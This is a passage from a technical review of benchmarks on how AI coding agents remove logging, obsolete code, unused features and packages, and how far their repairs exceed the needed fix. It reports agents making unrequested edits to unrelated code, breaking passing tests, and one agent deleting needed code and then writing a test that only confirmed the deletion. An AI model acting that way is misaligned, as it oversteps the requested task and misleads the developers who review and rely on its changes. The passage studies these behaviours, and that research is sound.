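The agents were good at recognizing supporting code that needed deleting, probably because an unused import is easier to spot than an unneeded log message. But in three quarters of those tasks they also changed something else. The 5.9% for replacements may be too low, because the scoring rule, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, treats any remaining edit to non-logging code as unrelated, and that could include the replacement the task called for.

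Agents that used more tokens didn't match the developers' changes more often. One combination used 1.10 million tokens per task and matched the developer's change 18.1% of the time, while Codex used 131,300 and matched it 18.3% of the time.

### Are developers' logging choices a fair standard?

Yuan and colleagues don't treat the developer's change as the only valid answer, and one of their examples shows why. In a Java project, the developer deleted a warning that appeared when the program couldn't find Conscrypt, a security library. The discussion of the change explained that Conscrypt is often absent for normal reasons. Claude Code kept the warning and removed log messages about Android versions instead. Another agent deleted the warning, so the task was possible, but the main argument for deleting it was in the discussion, which neither agent could see.

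Two of the agents did considerably better when the team gave them the commit message and any available discussion. Claude Code's rate of removing exactly the right logging code rose from 26.1% to 42.4%, and the rate for OpenHands with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 35.9% to 49.9%. General guidance about why developers remove logging raised these rates by a percentage point or less. Some of the improvement may have come from commit messages that revealed the answer, but it still suggests that many of the original mismatches occurred because the agents didn't know what the developers wanted.

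Developers also disagree about logging. *A Qualitative Study of the Benefits and Costs of Logging* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 66 experienced developers and studied 223 reports of logging problems. It found that developers weigh the benefits and drawbacks case by case. Some said log statements help them understand code, while others found that they make it harder to read. One thought too much logging was far better than none, and another logged only key events.

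In *How Do Developers' Profiles and Experiences Influence their Logging Practices?*, Rong, Gu and colleagues report responses from 91 people at 42 companies. Novices had fewer purposes in mind when they added logging and worried less about its side effects, though they improved quickly in their first year.

The right amount of logging depends on the project too. A fast database may need very little, while a program that schedules other programs needs a detailed record. *AL-Bench* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for adding log statements, therefore argues that no universal standard is possible. It also points out that comparing a model's log statements with a developer's can penalize the model for writing better ones.

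The same thing could happen with removal. *Learning from Mistakes* (2025) is about temporary debugging messages, which developers sometimes commit by accident. If a file in LogRem still contained such a message after the developer's change, an agent that deleted it would lose points for a sensible edit.

Developers often revise their own logging code. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for a project. When a pull request changed logging, later commits revised that logging 81.6% of the time if a person wrote the pull request and 77.2% of the time if an agent did.

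The same study offers little evidence on how agents handle requests to remove logging in everyday work. Ouatiti and colleagues had access to an issue or instruction file for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests, and only 12 of these included an instruction to remove logging. Two of the instructions were in issues, and the agents followed neither. The other ten pull requests came from a single project that required agents to delete their debugging messages before finishing. The agents complied in all ten, but they may never have added any such messages.

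The developer's change is therefore a reasonable reference for comparing agents, but a poor measure of how often they are wrong. A second developer given the same file and description might not match the first very often either, and LogRem includes no such comparison. The agents' edits to unrelated code are better evidence of a fault, since they depend less on taste in logging. Between 40% and 58% of outputs, depending on the agent and model, contained at least one such edit. Some could be justified, such as removing a variable that only a deleted message used, but it seems unlikely that all were.

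## Removing obsolete code, unused features and dependencies across a repository

In CanItDelete and LogRem, the model works on one file and is told that something in it must be removed. Cleaning up a whole repository (a project's files, usually with their history) is harder because the model also has to identify what is obsolete and what still depends on it. Searching the text of the other files doesn't find every use. For example, a Java program can build a component's name while running and then load that component, so the full name appears nowhere in the code. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) used 59 small cases to test three rule-based tools for removing unused Java code. Even the most cautious tool made mistakes with this kind of loading.

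### Old code put back into current projects

RepoClean tests this kind of cleanup with code that developers once deleted. Yuan and colleagues compared the latest version of each of 100 popular Python projects with versions up to 750 commits older. Wherever developers had deleted code without adding anything in the same place, the team extracted the deleted functions, classes and fragments of functions. They then put this code back into the latest version without overwriting anything, so deleting it again is certain to work.

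The benchmark has 200 tasks from 34 projects, and in each task the restored code makes at least one previously passing test file fail. On average, a task requires deleting 257 lines across 16 files, and 39 of its 70 test files fail at the start.

The agent receives the project without its history or these test files. It is told that code from an older version has come back, and it has an hour to find and remove that code while keeping everything the current version needs. The team then runs the hidden test files, and the task counts as resolved only if all of them pass.

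The restored code differs somewhat from the leftover code in real projects. For example, the developers of Jedi, a code-completion library, had dropped support for an old version of Python. The team's method restored a branch that handled that version but not the line defining a variable the branch checks, because the method skips code outside functions. Real leftover code often survives because it causes no trouble, whereas code that refers to a missing variable is easier to notice.

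### What the agents missed and what they broke

| Model | Tasks resolved | Failing test files repaired | Deletion recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 68.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |

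Most models repaired over half of the failing test files and made over half of the required deletions, but even GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 46 of 200 tasks. The repair figures are averages over tasks, and a task counts as zero if the agent also broke a test file that had passed.

In most of their 1,201 unresolved attempts, the agents deleted some of the old code but missed more than a tenth of it. They removed no lines in only 2.1% of these attempts, and made at least 90% of the required deletions in another 12.4%.

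All seven models also broke test files that had been passing. In 113 of the tasks, at least one test file passed at the start, and agents made such a file fail in 115 of the 791 attempts at these tasks (about 15%). In 72 of those 115 attempts, the agent also fixed a failing file, so an agent that only checked whether the original failures were going away could have missed the damage.

In one case from explainshell, a project that explains Unix commands, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. That test passed, but a hidden test that called the method failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the opposite mistake in a Jedi task. It kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state, which it should have deleted, and added a new method for restoring that state.

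The one-hour limit hurt some models more than others. GPT-6 Astra averaged 34 steps per task, and all its failures were patches it had submitted as finished. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 293 steps, and 62% of its failures were timeouts. It solved only three fewer tasks than GPT-6 Astra, so a longer limit might have changed their ranking.

### When the request doesn't mention old code

Yuan and colleagues changed only the instructions on a 40-task subset. In one version, they added the names of the files that contained old code. In another, they removed all mention of old code and wrote only that the project wasn't working and needed fixing.

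| Model | Measure | Cleanup request | Cleanup request with file names | General repair request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Resolved | 15.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Deletion recall | 69.5% | 84.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Resolved | 20.0% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Deletion recall | 69.7% | 77.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Resolved | 10.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
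| Qwen3.8-27B | Deletion recall | 50.0% | 47.1% | 21.8% |

With the file names, GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 11 tasks instead of 6. One of the other two models resolved one more task, and the other resolved one fewer. GPT-6.1 Sol still failed most tasks, so finding the right files is only part of the difficulty.

The general request had a much larger effect on deletion. Recall fell by 28.2 to 37.1 percentage points, roughly halving, while the average share of failing test files that the agents repaired changed by less than 7 points in either direction. The agents restored about as much of the lost behaviour as before but left most of the old code in place.

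This looks like a reluctance to delete, but the general request also left out the cause of the failures and included an instruction to avoid unrelated edits. In each task, the restored code as a whole only has to break one test file, so some of it may be harmless, and an agent that left that part alone was arguably following its instructions.

The result still matters in practice because someone who reports a broken program often doesn't know that old code is to blame. In CanItDelete, by contrast, stronger wording made almost no difference to explicit deletion requests. Together, the results suggest that models will delete a good deal when asked, but often don't treat cleanup as part of a repair.

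### Removing features that a user doesn't need

Debloating removes working features that a particular user doesn't need. For example, someone who only uses a program to decompress files could do without its compression code. A smaller program is easier to maintain and gives attackers less to exploit. One common method, coverage analysis, runs the program on examples of what the user needs, records which lines run, and deletes the rest.

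This method can remove code the user needs, because a few examples never exercise all of it. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by comparing the output of existing tools, none of which used a language model, with versions of 11 programs trimmed by hand. Two people trimmed each program independently and agreed closely about what could be removed.

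Chisel, a tool that keeps deleting code as long as the tests pass, removed an average of 73% of the needed lines and left 10% of the unneeded ones. CovA uses coverage analysis to find the code that ran, then keeps it along with code that seems related. It removed 29% of the needed lines and left 57% of the unneeded ones. Three tools that mainly analyse code without running it removed at most 6% of the needed functions on average, but left 66% to 85% of the unneeded ones.

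Some of the removed code mattered only when something went wrong, such as the error message shown when the system fails to create a folder. When a tool called Blade trimmed rm, the Unix file-deletion command, it removed a check that stops rm from following links to the current and parent folders. When Blade tested this version, rm deleted a system folder and crashed the whole process.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating*, combined a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, with coverage analysis in a system called LEADER. The model reads the program's manual, identifies the features that the user's examples involve, and writes more tests for those features. Coverage analysis then marks the lines that no test runs, and security scanners flag problems that deleting them would cause. Next, the model goes through the program one function at a time, deciding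 what to delete or rewrite. If the new function doesn't compile or fails a test, the model is given the error and tries again, for at most three attempts.

The researchers gave each tool a tenth of the available tests and used the rest to check whether each trimmed program still produced the right output. They used 10 Unix programs and 15 programs from SIR, a collection for software research.

| Method | Unix programs: correct output | Unix programs: statements removed | SIR: correct output | SIR: statements removed |
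|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovA | 73% | 65% | 68% | 39% |
| Razor | 69% | not measured | 88% | not measured |
| LEADER | 96% | 54% | 95% | 31% |
| Coverage analysis with every test | 98% | 38% | 98% | 22% |

LEADER kept far more of the needed behaviour than CovA, the tool that Lin and colleagues treat as its main rival. Razor, which trims compiled programs, came much closer to LEADER on the SIR programs. The last row gives the results for coverage analysis when it can use all the tests, including those used for scoring. LEADER removed more code than this without access to those tests, partly because it also rewrites code. For example, it cut one function that recognizes spaces and tabs from 21 statements to one without removing any feature.

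The model helped preserve features mainly by writing tests. Without the extra tests, correct output on the Unix programs fell from 96% to 63%. When the researchers kept the tests but deleted everything the coverage analysis marked, instead of letting the model decide about each function, correct output was 97% and the size reduction fell from 54% to 40%. The model's decisions therefore made the programs smaller but not more correct.

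The security results are harder to judge, partly because the vulnerabilities counted are warnings from a scanner, and scanners raise many false alarms. LEADER eliminated an average of 396.4 of these per program, about 12% more than CovA's 354.8, and introduced 76.1, compared with CovA's 364.9. But LEADER also used the same scanner's warnings while trimming, which gave it an advantage over the other tools on this measure. It did worse than CovA on another common measure, the number of code fragments that an attacker could reuse, which it reduced by 20% on the Unix programs, compared with CovA's 26%.

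Nobody appears to have compared LEADER's output with the hand-trimmed programs, although 10 of the 11 are also in LEADER's benchmarks. Such a comparison would show whether LEADER keeps the error handling that ordinary tests never reach.

### Letting tests decide what to delete

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Order Is the Guarantee*, leave less of the decision to the model, which only suggests candidate deletions. Their system, DelScout, tries deleting one statement at a time from a short Python program. It goes through the candidates in turn, running the tests after each, and keeps the first deletion that passes. The language model is small, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and is trained to score how likely a deletion is to pass.

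Each test run takes time, so the list has to be short. Let $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ be the candidates chosen by a fixed rule, such as trying the shortest statements first, and $m_1, m_2$ the model's best suggestions that aren't already on the list. The researchers tried two orders:

$$\text{mixed: } s_1, s_2, s_3, m_1, m_2 \qquad\qquad \text{rule first: } s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4, s_5, m_1, m_2$$

The mixed order takes no more attempts than trying five candidates from the rule, but it can miss a deletion that $s_4$ or $s_5$ would have found. The rule-first order tries the model's suggestions only after all five of the rule's candidates have failed, which means extra test runs. The model can therefore add successful deletions without displacing any that the rule would have found, as long as the tests give the same result every time.

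On about 500 programs from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the rule alone found an acceptable deletion in an average of 14.1% of programs, and the mixed order in 15.4%. The mixed order did better in all nine comparisons, but the gain is small.

The model's suggestions were less reliable on programs unlike those it had trained on. On HumanEval, another set of exercises, the rule found an acceptable deletion in 93.3% of programs, while three versions of the model working alone found one in 59.2% to 97.0%. Trying the rule first avoided such losses. Across three unfamiliar benchmarks, this raised average success by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points over the rule alone but required 4.8% to 62.5% more test runs.

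Stricter tests eliminated the gain on MBPP. On 170 programs with additional tests, the rule and the mixed order each made 11 acceptable deletions. Of the deletions that the original tests had accepted, the stricter tests rejected seven from the mixed order and three from the rule. The guarantee therefore applies to the number of deletions that pass the tests, and a deletion that passes may still be wrong.

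Deletions that pass the tests may also be trivial. On HumanEval with stricter tests, the rule's single deletions removed 56% of the characters on average, but many of them probably removed the written description at the top of a function rather than redundant code.

### Unused packages and needless additions

Most projects depend on packages, which are code written by other people. A project lists its packages in a configuration file and imports them in the code that uses them. Unused packages slow down installation and can introduce security problems.

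No published study appears to measure how well language models find and remove unused packages in existing projects. Programs without language models already do some of this work. *PyTrim* (Karakatsanis, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based tool that deletes unused Python packages and their imports. Given the packages that developers had removed in 37 earlier cleanups, the tool matched the developers' edits in 59 of 60 files. The team then used it to look for unused packages in 971 projects and proposed removals in 39 of them. By publication, maintainers had accepted 14 proposals and closed six, and the other 19 were still under review.

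Unused imports within a file are also easy to remove. On BigCodeBench-Hard, one of DelScout's benchmarks, they made up 61 of the fixed rule's 89 successful deletions. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found unused imports in 9.4% of the Python snippets that models wrote in real conversations, though a snippet may import something that only later code uses.

Removing a package that the project still uses also requires replacing the functions it provides. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) examined replacing packages with model-written code that relies only on Python's standard library. Models needed one or two rounds to write simple modules, but they needed a developer's guidance on the design of larger ones. The project ends up with one fewer package but more of its own code to maintain.

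More evidence exists on whether agents add packages, but it conflicts. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counted 53,277 package changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents, and 45% of the changes were additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% version updates. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from the same collection and found that only 1.3% added a new package.

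A few pull requests that each add many packages could explain part of the difference, since Twist and Zhang found that some set up entire new projects. But they counted only 2,128 additions in total, while the other study's percentages imply about 24,000. The studies also covered different languages and extracted the changes differently, but that may not be enough to explain such a large gap. Neither study shows how many of the additions were unnecessary. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would include tasks where a new package is unjustified, but have not yet published results for any model.

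The most direct evidence of needless additions comes from new programs. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) asked Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist to write 50 programs in each of four languages. They marked beforehand which tasks a language's built-in library could handle on its own. On those tasks, Claude Code listed at least one outside package 91.8% of the time, averaged over the four languages. Across all tasks and agents, about 49% of the packages listed for JavaScript programs never loaded when the program ran, compared with about 5% for Python and Java.

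The instructions probably encouraged some of this, because they required a file listing every package, including those that other packages need, and a guide explaining them. A package that didn't load in one run may be necessary in another, and an outside package can be a sensible choice even when the built-in library would do. But Codex received the same instructions and added far fewer packages in Python and JavaScript, so the instructions alone don't explain why Claude Code added so many.

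## Repairs whose smallest correct fix is known

Zhu and colleagues damaged functions on purpose, so they know a small fix that works for each one. That makes repairs to these functions easier to judge than a new program written by an agent, where nobody can say exactly how much of the code is unnecessary.

The 400 functions come from BigCodeBench, a public set of Python tasks with solutions and tests. Each model got a description of what the function should do, then the damaged version, then the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." It was also told to leave the function's name, inputs and documentation alone.

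### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One of these functions had a boundary that was off by one, and changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled the curves the function worked on. It also passed all five tests, though none of these additions were needed to pass them.

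The researchers then gave the same buggy function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, depending on the model.

The table shows results on all 400 functions for models with extended reasoning switched on. An excess distance of 0.30 means the model's changes beyond the known fix were roughly 30% of the function's length. The averages cover only repairs that passed the tests. The last two columns show results when the model was also asked to preserve the original code.

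| Model | Functions repaired | Excess distance | Repaired when asked to preserve code | Excess when asked to preserve code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| GLM 5.1 | 87.5% | 0.100 | 87.0% | 0.070 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
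| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

With the ordinary request, GPT-5.5 had four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7. Without extended reasoning, the two models scored 0.299 and 0.070.

Newer models are not always much more restrained. Without extended reasoning, the excess fell from 0.278 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.310 for GPT-4.1 to 0.299 for GPT-5.5.

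Models that made larger edits did not repair more functions. The team tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Every combination that repaired at least 85% of the functions had an excess below 0.15, and none with an excess above 0.25 repaired more than 83%. Weaker models may be worse at both repairing functions and keeping edits small, but rewriting a working line also risks breaking it.

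Many repairs were small, which the averages don't show. In a larger experiment, five leading models tried to repair 2,000 damaged versions of the functions and produced 8,195 repairs that passed. About 32% were no larger than the known fix, and another 17% were only slightly larger (an excess of up to 0.1). Only 530 repairs (6.5%) had an excess of 0.5 or more, and 213 of those came from GPT-5.5.

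### What the extra changes were

GPT-5.5 sorted these 530 large edits into categories, without being told which model had written each one. A repair could belong to several categories.

- 64.2% added defensive code, such as input checks and fallbacks.
- 63.2% rewrote the way data moved through the function, in effect solving the task again.
- 34.7% changed what the function returned or its effects on other data. In one case, GPT-5.5 made a function write a single list instead of one record per line, and the tests still passed.
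- 23.6% added features. DeepSeek V3.2, asked to fix two wrong numbers in a plotting function, also gave the plot a legend, a grid and lines for the mean.
- 3.2% added backup resources, such as a built-in list of common words in case the usual one was missing.

Without GPT-5.5's own repairs, the share with defensive code falls to 53.0% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 69.7%. Five models that labelled a sample of 500 repairs agreed well on most categories but only moderately on changed outputs, so the figure for that category is the least certain.

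Adding defensive code and new features fits an additive bias. Rewriting data flow fits less well, because the model deletes working code and replaces it. The problem with many of these models seems to be more that they replace too much code than that they delete too little.

Some of the extra code might be welcome in other circumstances, such as checks that reject bad inputs in a function about to be published. But the three developers who found smaller repairs easier to review also judged the repair with the smaller excess more faithful to the original in 96.9% of the pairs with a clear majority. Added cognitive complexity matched their judgments less often, in 72.7% of cases for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

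The earlier finding that 82.3% of large repairs contained unnecessary edits is based on one person's judgment of 100 repairs, four of which were unclear and left out. The developers who compared pairs of repairs were acquaintances of the researchers, although they didn't know which model had written each repair.

### Asking for a smaller edit

To test whether models could avoid over-editing, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of the request. Average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with decreases in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Added cognitive complexity dropped by 26.6%. The share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points to 83.7%, with increases in 40 of the 50 combinations.

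This suggests that models over-edit largely by default, not because they are unable to make smaller fixes. When asked to preserve the code, the same models made smaller changes and repaired slightly more functions. If they had been making large edits because they couldn't find the fault or didn't know a small fix, the request would not have helped, and they might well have repaired fewer functions.

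The instruction did not remove the differences between models. Even when asked to preserve code, GPT-5.5 had about twice the excess that Claude Opus 4.7 had without being asked. Stronger wording may reduce the rest. The team tried several versions on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model with downloadable weights:

| Instruction to Qwen3-14B | Functions repaired | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
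| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

A three-line limit cut the excess editing by about 80%, and the model repaired as many functions as before, so most of the extra editing was unnecessary. But no known fix in this benchmark touches more than two lines, so the limit nearly revealed the size of the fix, which people who report a bug rarely know.

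The ordinary request asked the model to "complete" the function, which could suggest that something was missing and may have encouraged some additions. But models also over-edited on a second benchmark, where the request contained no such word.

Training may be one reason models over-edit by default. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for correct repairs made its repairs more accurate but worsened its over-editing.

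### Reasoning and size

More reasoning has no consistent effect on the size of repairs. Zhu and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. With the ordinary request, the reasoning version had less excess in 12 pairs and more in eight. Excess fell from 0.267 to 0.182 for Qwen3-235B but rose from 0.327 to 0.395 for GPT-5.4. These figures are only roughly comparable, because each version's average covers only the functions it repaired.

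In a comparison of some newer models, limited to functions that each model repaired both with and without reasoning, reasoning slightly reduced the excess editing for most of them. With reasoning, GPT-5.5's edits stayed about the same size but added more branches and nesting. When asked to preserve the original code, DeepSeek V3.2 changed more of it with reasoning than without. Longer reasoning can help a model find a small fix, but it can also lead the model to find more things to check.

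Larger models didn't consistently over-edit less either. The team tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. A single small increase could be chance, but it gives no reason to expect that larger models will stop over-editing on their own.

### Bugs written by language models

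The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also starts with working programs, but uses language models to write the bugs. The team first tried simple swaps of operators and values, but these were too easy to fix. Leading models passed the tests at least 90% of the time, and at least 90% of the lines they changed were necessary. So the team gave GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a task description, a correct program and a type of defect, and asked for a realistic bug made by adding, deleting or changing one line. The team kept only bugs that made a test fail, then combined up to four of them in one program, at least three lines apart.

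Because the team knows the fix for each bug, it can check the model's repairs one at a time. It matches each known fix with the nearest block of lines in the model's edit. It then builds a version of the program that has the model's change for that bug and the known fixes for all the others. If this version passes the tests, the model gets credit for fixing that bug.

Let $k$ be the number of bugs and $N$ the number of lines the model edited. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the model fixed bug $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and let $n_i$ be the number of lines in the model's change that the fix needs. Then

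$$\text{edit precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i\, n_i, \qquad \text{bug recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i.$$

Suppose a program has two bugs, each fixable by changing one line, and the model fixes both but edits ten lines. Recall is 2/2 = 1, and precision is 2/10 = 0.2. To allow for reasonable fixes that are slightly longer, $n_i$ can exceed the length of the known fix by up to two lines. A complete rewrite still has low precision, because most of its lines get no credit.

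The main set has 5,751 programs with one-line bugs. A second set, PDB-Wild, has 484 programs with multi-line bugs, including 228 programs from real code repositories. It allows only one extra line per bug. In both sets, the models were instructed to make minimal edits.

| Set | Model | Edit precision | Bug recall | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
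| One-line bugs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| One-line bugs | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| One-line bugs | GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| PDB-Wild | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| PDB-Wild | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| PDB-Wild | GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| PDB-Wild | GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

The precision figures are low partly because the team removed 1,838 one-line tasks that at least seven of nine models had solved perfectly. With those tasks included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was 50.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 78.1%.

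On one-line bugs, recall understates how many bugs GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fixed, because the scoring can't always match parts of a rewritten program with the known fixes. Both models have a lower recall than pass rate, even though a program that passes every test should have no detectable bugs left.

GPT-5.5 made less precise edits than Claude Opus 4.7, as it did on the simpler faults, but this time it passed the tests more often. Smaller edits therefore don't always go with more successful repairs.

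OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol also over-edits. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,205 of the one-line tasks. The model passed 86.1% and edited 4.1 lines on average, but its precision was only 61.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 82.0%, with a precision of 53.5%.

### How much the instruction matters

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also tested models on 500 one-line tasks with a simpler prompt, which asked them to debug the code but did not tell them to make minimal edits or avoid writing a new solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B fell below 60%, and GPT-5.1-Codex was below 20%.

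Gemini 2.5 Pro could make small repairs but usually didn't unless asked, which supports the view that over-editing is a default. GPT-5.1-Codex is harder to explain, because most of its line edits were unnecessary even when it was asked to make small repairs. The instruction may not be enough to override its tendency to rewrite, or the model may have trouble locating the bugs. Precision scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

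On another 500 tasks, models got up to three attempts, along with the tests and any error messages. They fixed more bugs and passed more often, but the precision of their edits stayed the same or fell in most cases. Claude Code had the highest precision in this setting, at about 50%.

A manual check suggests that low precision usually means unnecessary editing. Experienced Python programmers rated how targeted patches were, and their ratings correlated fairly well with precision (a rank correlation of 0.72). The team also examined patches that fixed every bug but had imperfect precision. In 66.8% of these, the model had changed other code that was already correct, and in 7.8% it had rewritten the whole solution. It had added redundant checks in 9.8%, a much smaller share than in the large edits that GPT-5.5 classified. The two groups are not directly comparable, but the instruction to make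 minimal edits may have discouraged redundant checks more than rewriting.

Unneeded edits can also hide new mistakes. The team submitted 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests to LeetCode, a programming site with more thorough tests, and the site rejected four. The rejected patches had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the rest. Four patches are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is consistent with large rewrites being riskier.

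### Longer functions and real requests

Artificial bugs may differ from natural ones in ways that affect how models repair them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested for this by asking experienced programmers to tell its bugs from those in DebugBench, an older benchmark. The programmers were right only 55% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that its bugs look natural. But the paper also describes DebugBench as synthetic, in which case the programmers were comparing two sets of artificial bugs.

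The excess also depends on the length of the function. Ten lines of input checks double the length of a ten-line function but add only 1% to a 1,000-line file. An excess of 0.30 on a short function therefore doesn't mean that a model would needlessly change 30% of a large file.

Real requests usually ask for a change in behaviour rather than the reversal of a slip, and advice to preserve code may be less effective for them. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) studied changes developers had made to Rust functions of 20 to 200 lines. They gave Olmo3 7B, a small open model, a strict prompt that listed what to leave alone, such as variable names and control flow. Its edits became slightly smaller on code written by three of five models, and larger on code written by the other two. Olmo3 7B passed all the tests on less than a quarter of the tasks with or without the strict prompt,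 so it may have been too weak to follow the advice. The result is a reason not to assume that one added sentence works for every model and task, but it is weak evidence about stronger models.

The same experiment found that over-editing can depend on which model wrote the code, an effect that a benchmark with a single version of each function would miss. Each of five models wrote its own version of a function, and then every model made the same requested change to all the versions. The four models with downloadable weights changed less of their own code than of another model's in 14 of 16 pairings, though the difference was statistically significant in only seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. Some of the extra editing was stylistic. Olmo3 7B, for example, renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" while making an unrelated change. Someone still has to review a rename like that,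 even though it adds and removes nothing of substance.

Short functions with small faults are also a poor test of whether models miss deletions. The known repairs in the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues are too small to require removing much code. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes some bugs that consist of an added line the model has to delete, but it groups results by type of defect rather than by whether the fix adds or deletes code. A model could therefore do well on both benchmarks and still leave behind code that a larger repair makes obsolete.

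## What coding agents leave in and add when they fix real issues

Repairs to real projects are often large enough to make old code obsolete, so they can show whether models delete it. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for leftover code in the patches of five models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard: GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and SAGE, a system from Salesforce. The entries date from the second half of 2025, and all of them used the open-source agent program OpenHands, which makes the models easier to compare.

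### Deletions that the models didn't make

In 377 of the 500 tasks, the developer removed at least one line of non-test code without putting it back in the same function or class. All five models solved 197 of these tasks, and all five failed another 57. The comparison covers only these two groups, so within each group every model had the same tasks and the same outcome.

| Model | Deletion recall, solved tasks | Deletion precision, solved tasks | Deletion recall, failed tasks | Deletion precision, failed tasks |
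|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 30.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 29.9% | 35.6% |
| SAGE | 68.0% | 66.2% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.5% | 70.7% | 24.0% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.2% | 70.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% |

Even when their patches passed the tests, the models missed an average of 28% to 35% of the developer's deletions. But the median recall on these solved tasks was 100% for every model, so each model deleted everything the developer did in at least half of them.

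Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that every model deletes less than the developers do. The results on the failed tasks fit that conclusion well, because precision is higher than recall. On the solved tasks the two are about equal, as we would expect if the models deleted roughly as many lines as the developers but chose some different ones. Averages over tasks can't show whether this happened, but the models could often have rewritten one part of a function while the developer removed another.

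Looking in the wrong file explains little of the gap. On the solved tasks, the models edited the right file for 92.5% to 94.4% of the lines that developers removed, and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%. But they deleted only 44.6% to 51.6% of the lines. These last figures give every line equal weight, so tasks with large deletions count for more. They are lower than the recall in the table, which means the models deleted a smaller share of the lines when there was more to delete.

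### Guard-and-Go

To find out what the models did instead of deleting code, Ebrahimi and colleagues had a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, compare 2,358 patches with the developers' versions. Of the 1,703 patches that passed the tests, 494 (29.0%) kept the logic the developer had removed and added a condition or detour around it. They call this pattern Guard-and-Go.

Here is a made-up example. Suppose a company's letters to customers begin with the output of this function:

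```python
def greeting(name):
    name = name.title()
    return "Dear " + name
```

The middle line capitalizes the first letter of each word and makes the other letters lower case, so "McDonald" becomes "Mcdonald". A customer complains, and the developer fixes the problem by deleting that line. A Guard-and-Go patch might look like this instead:

```python
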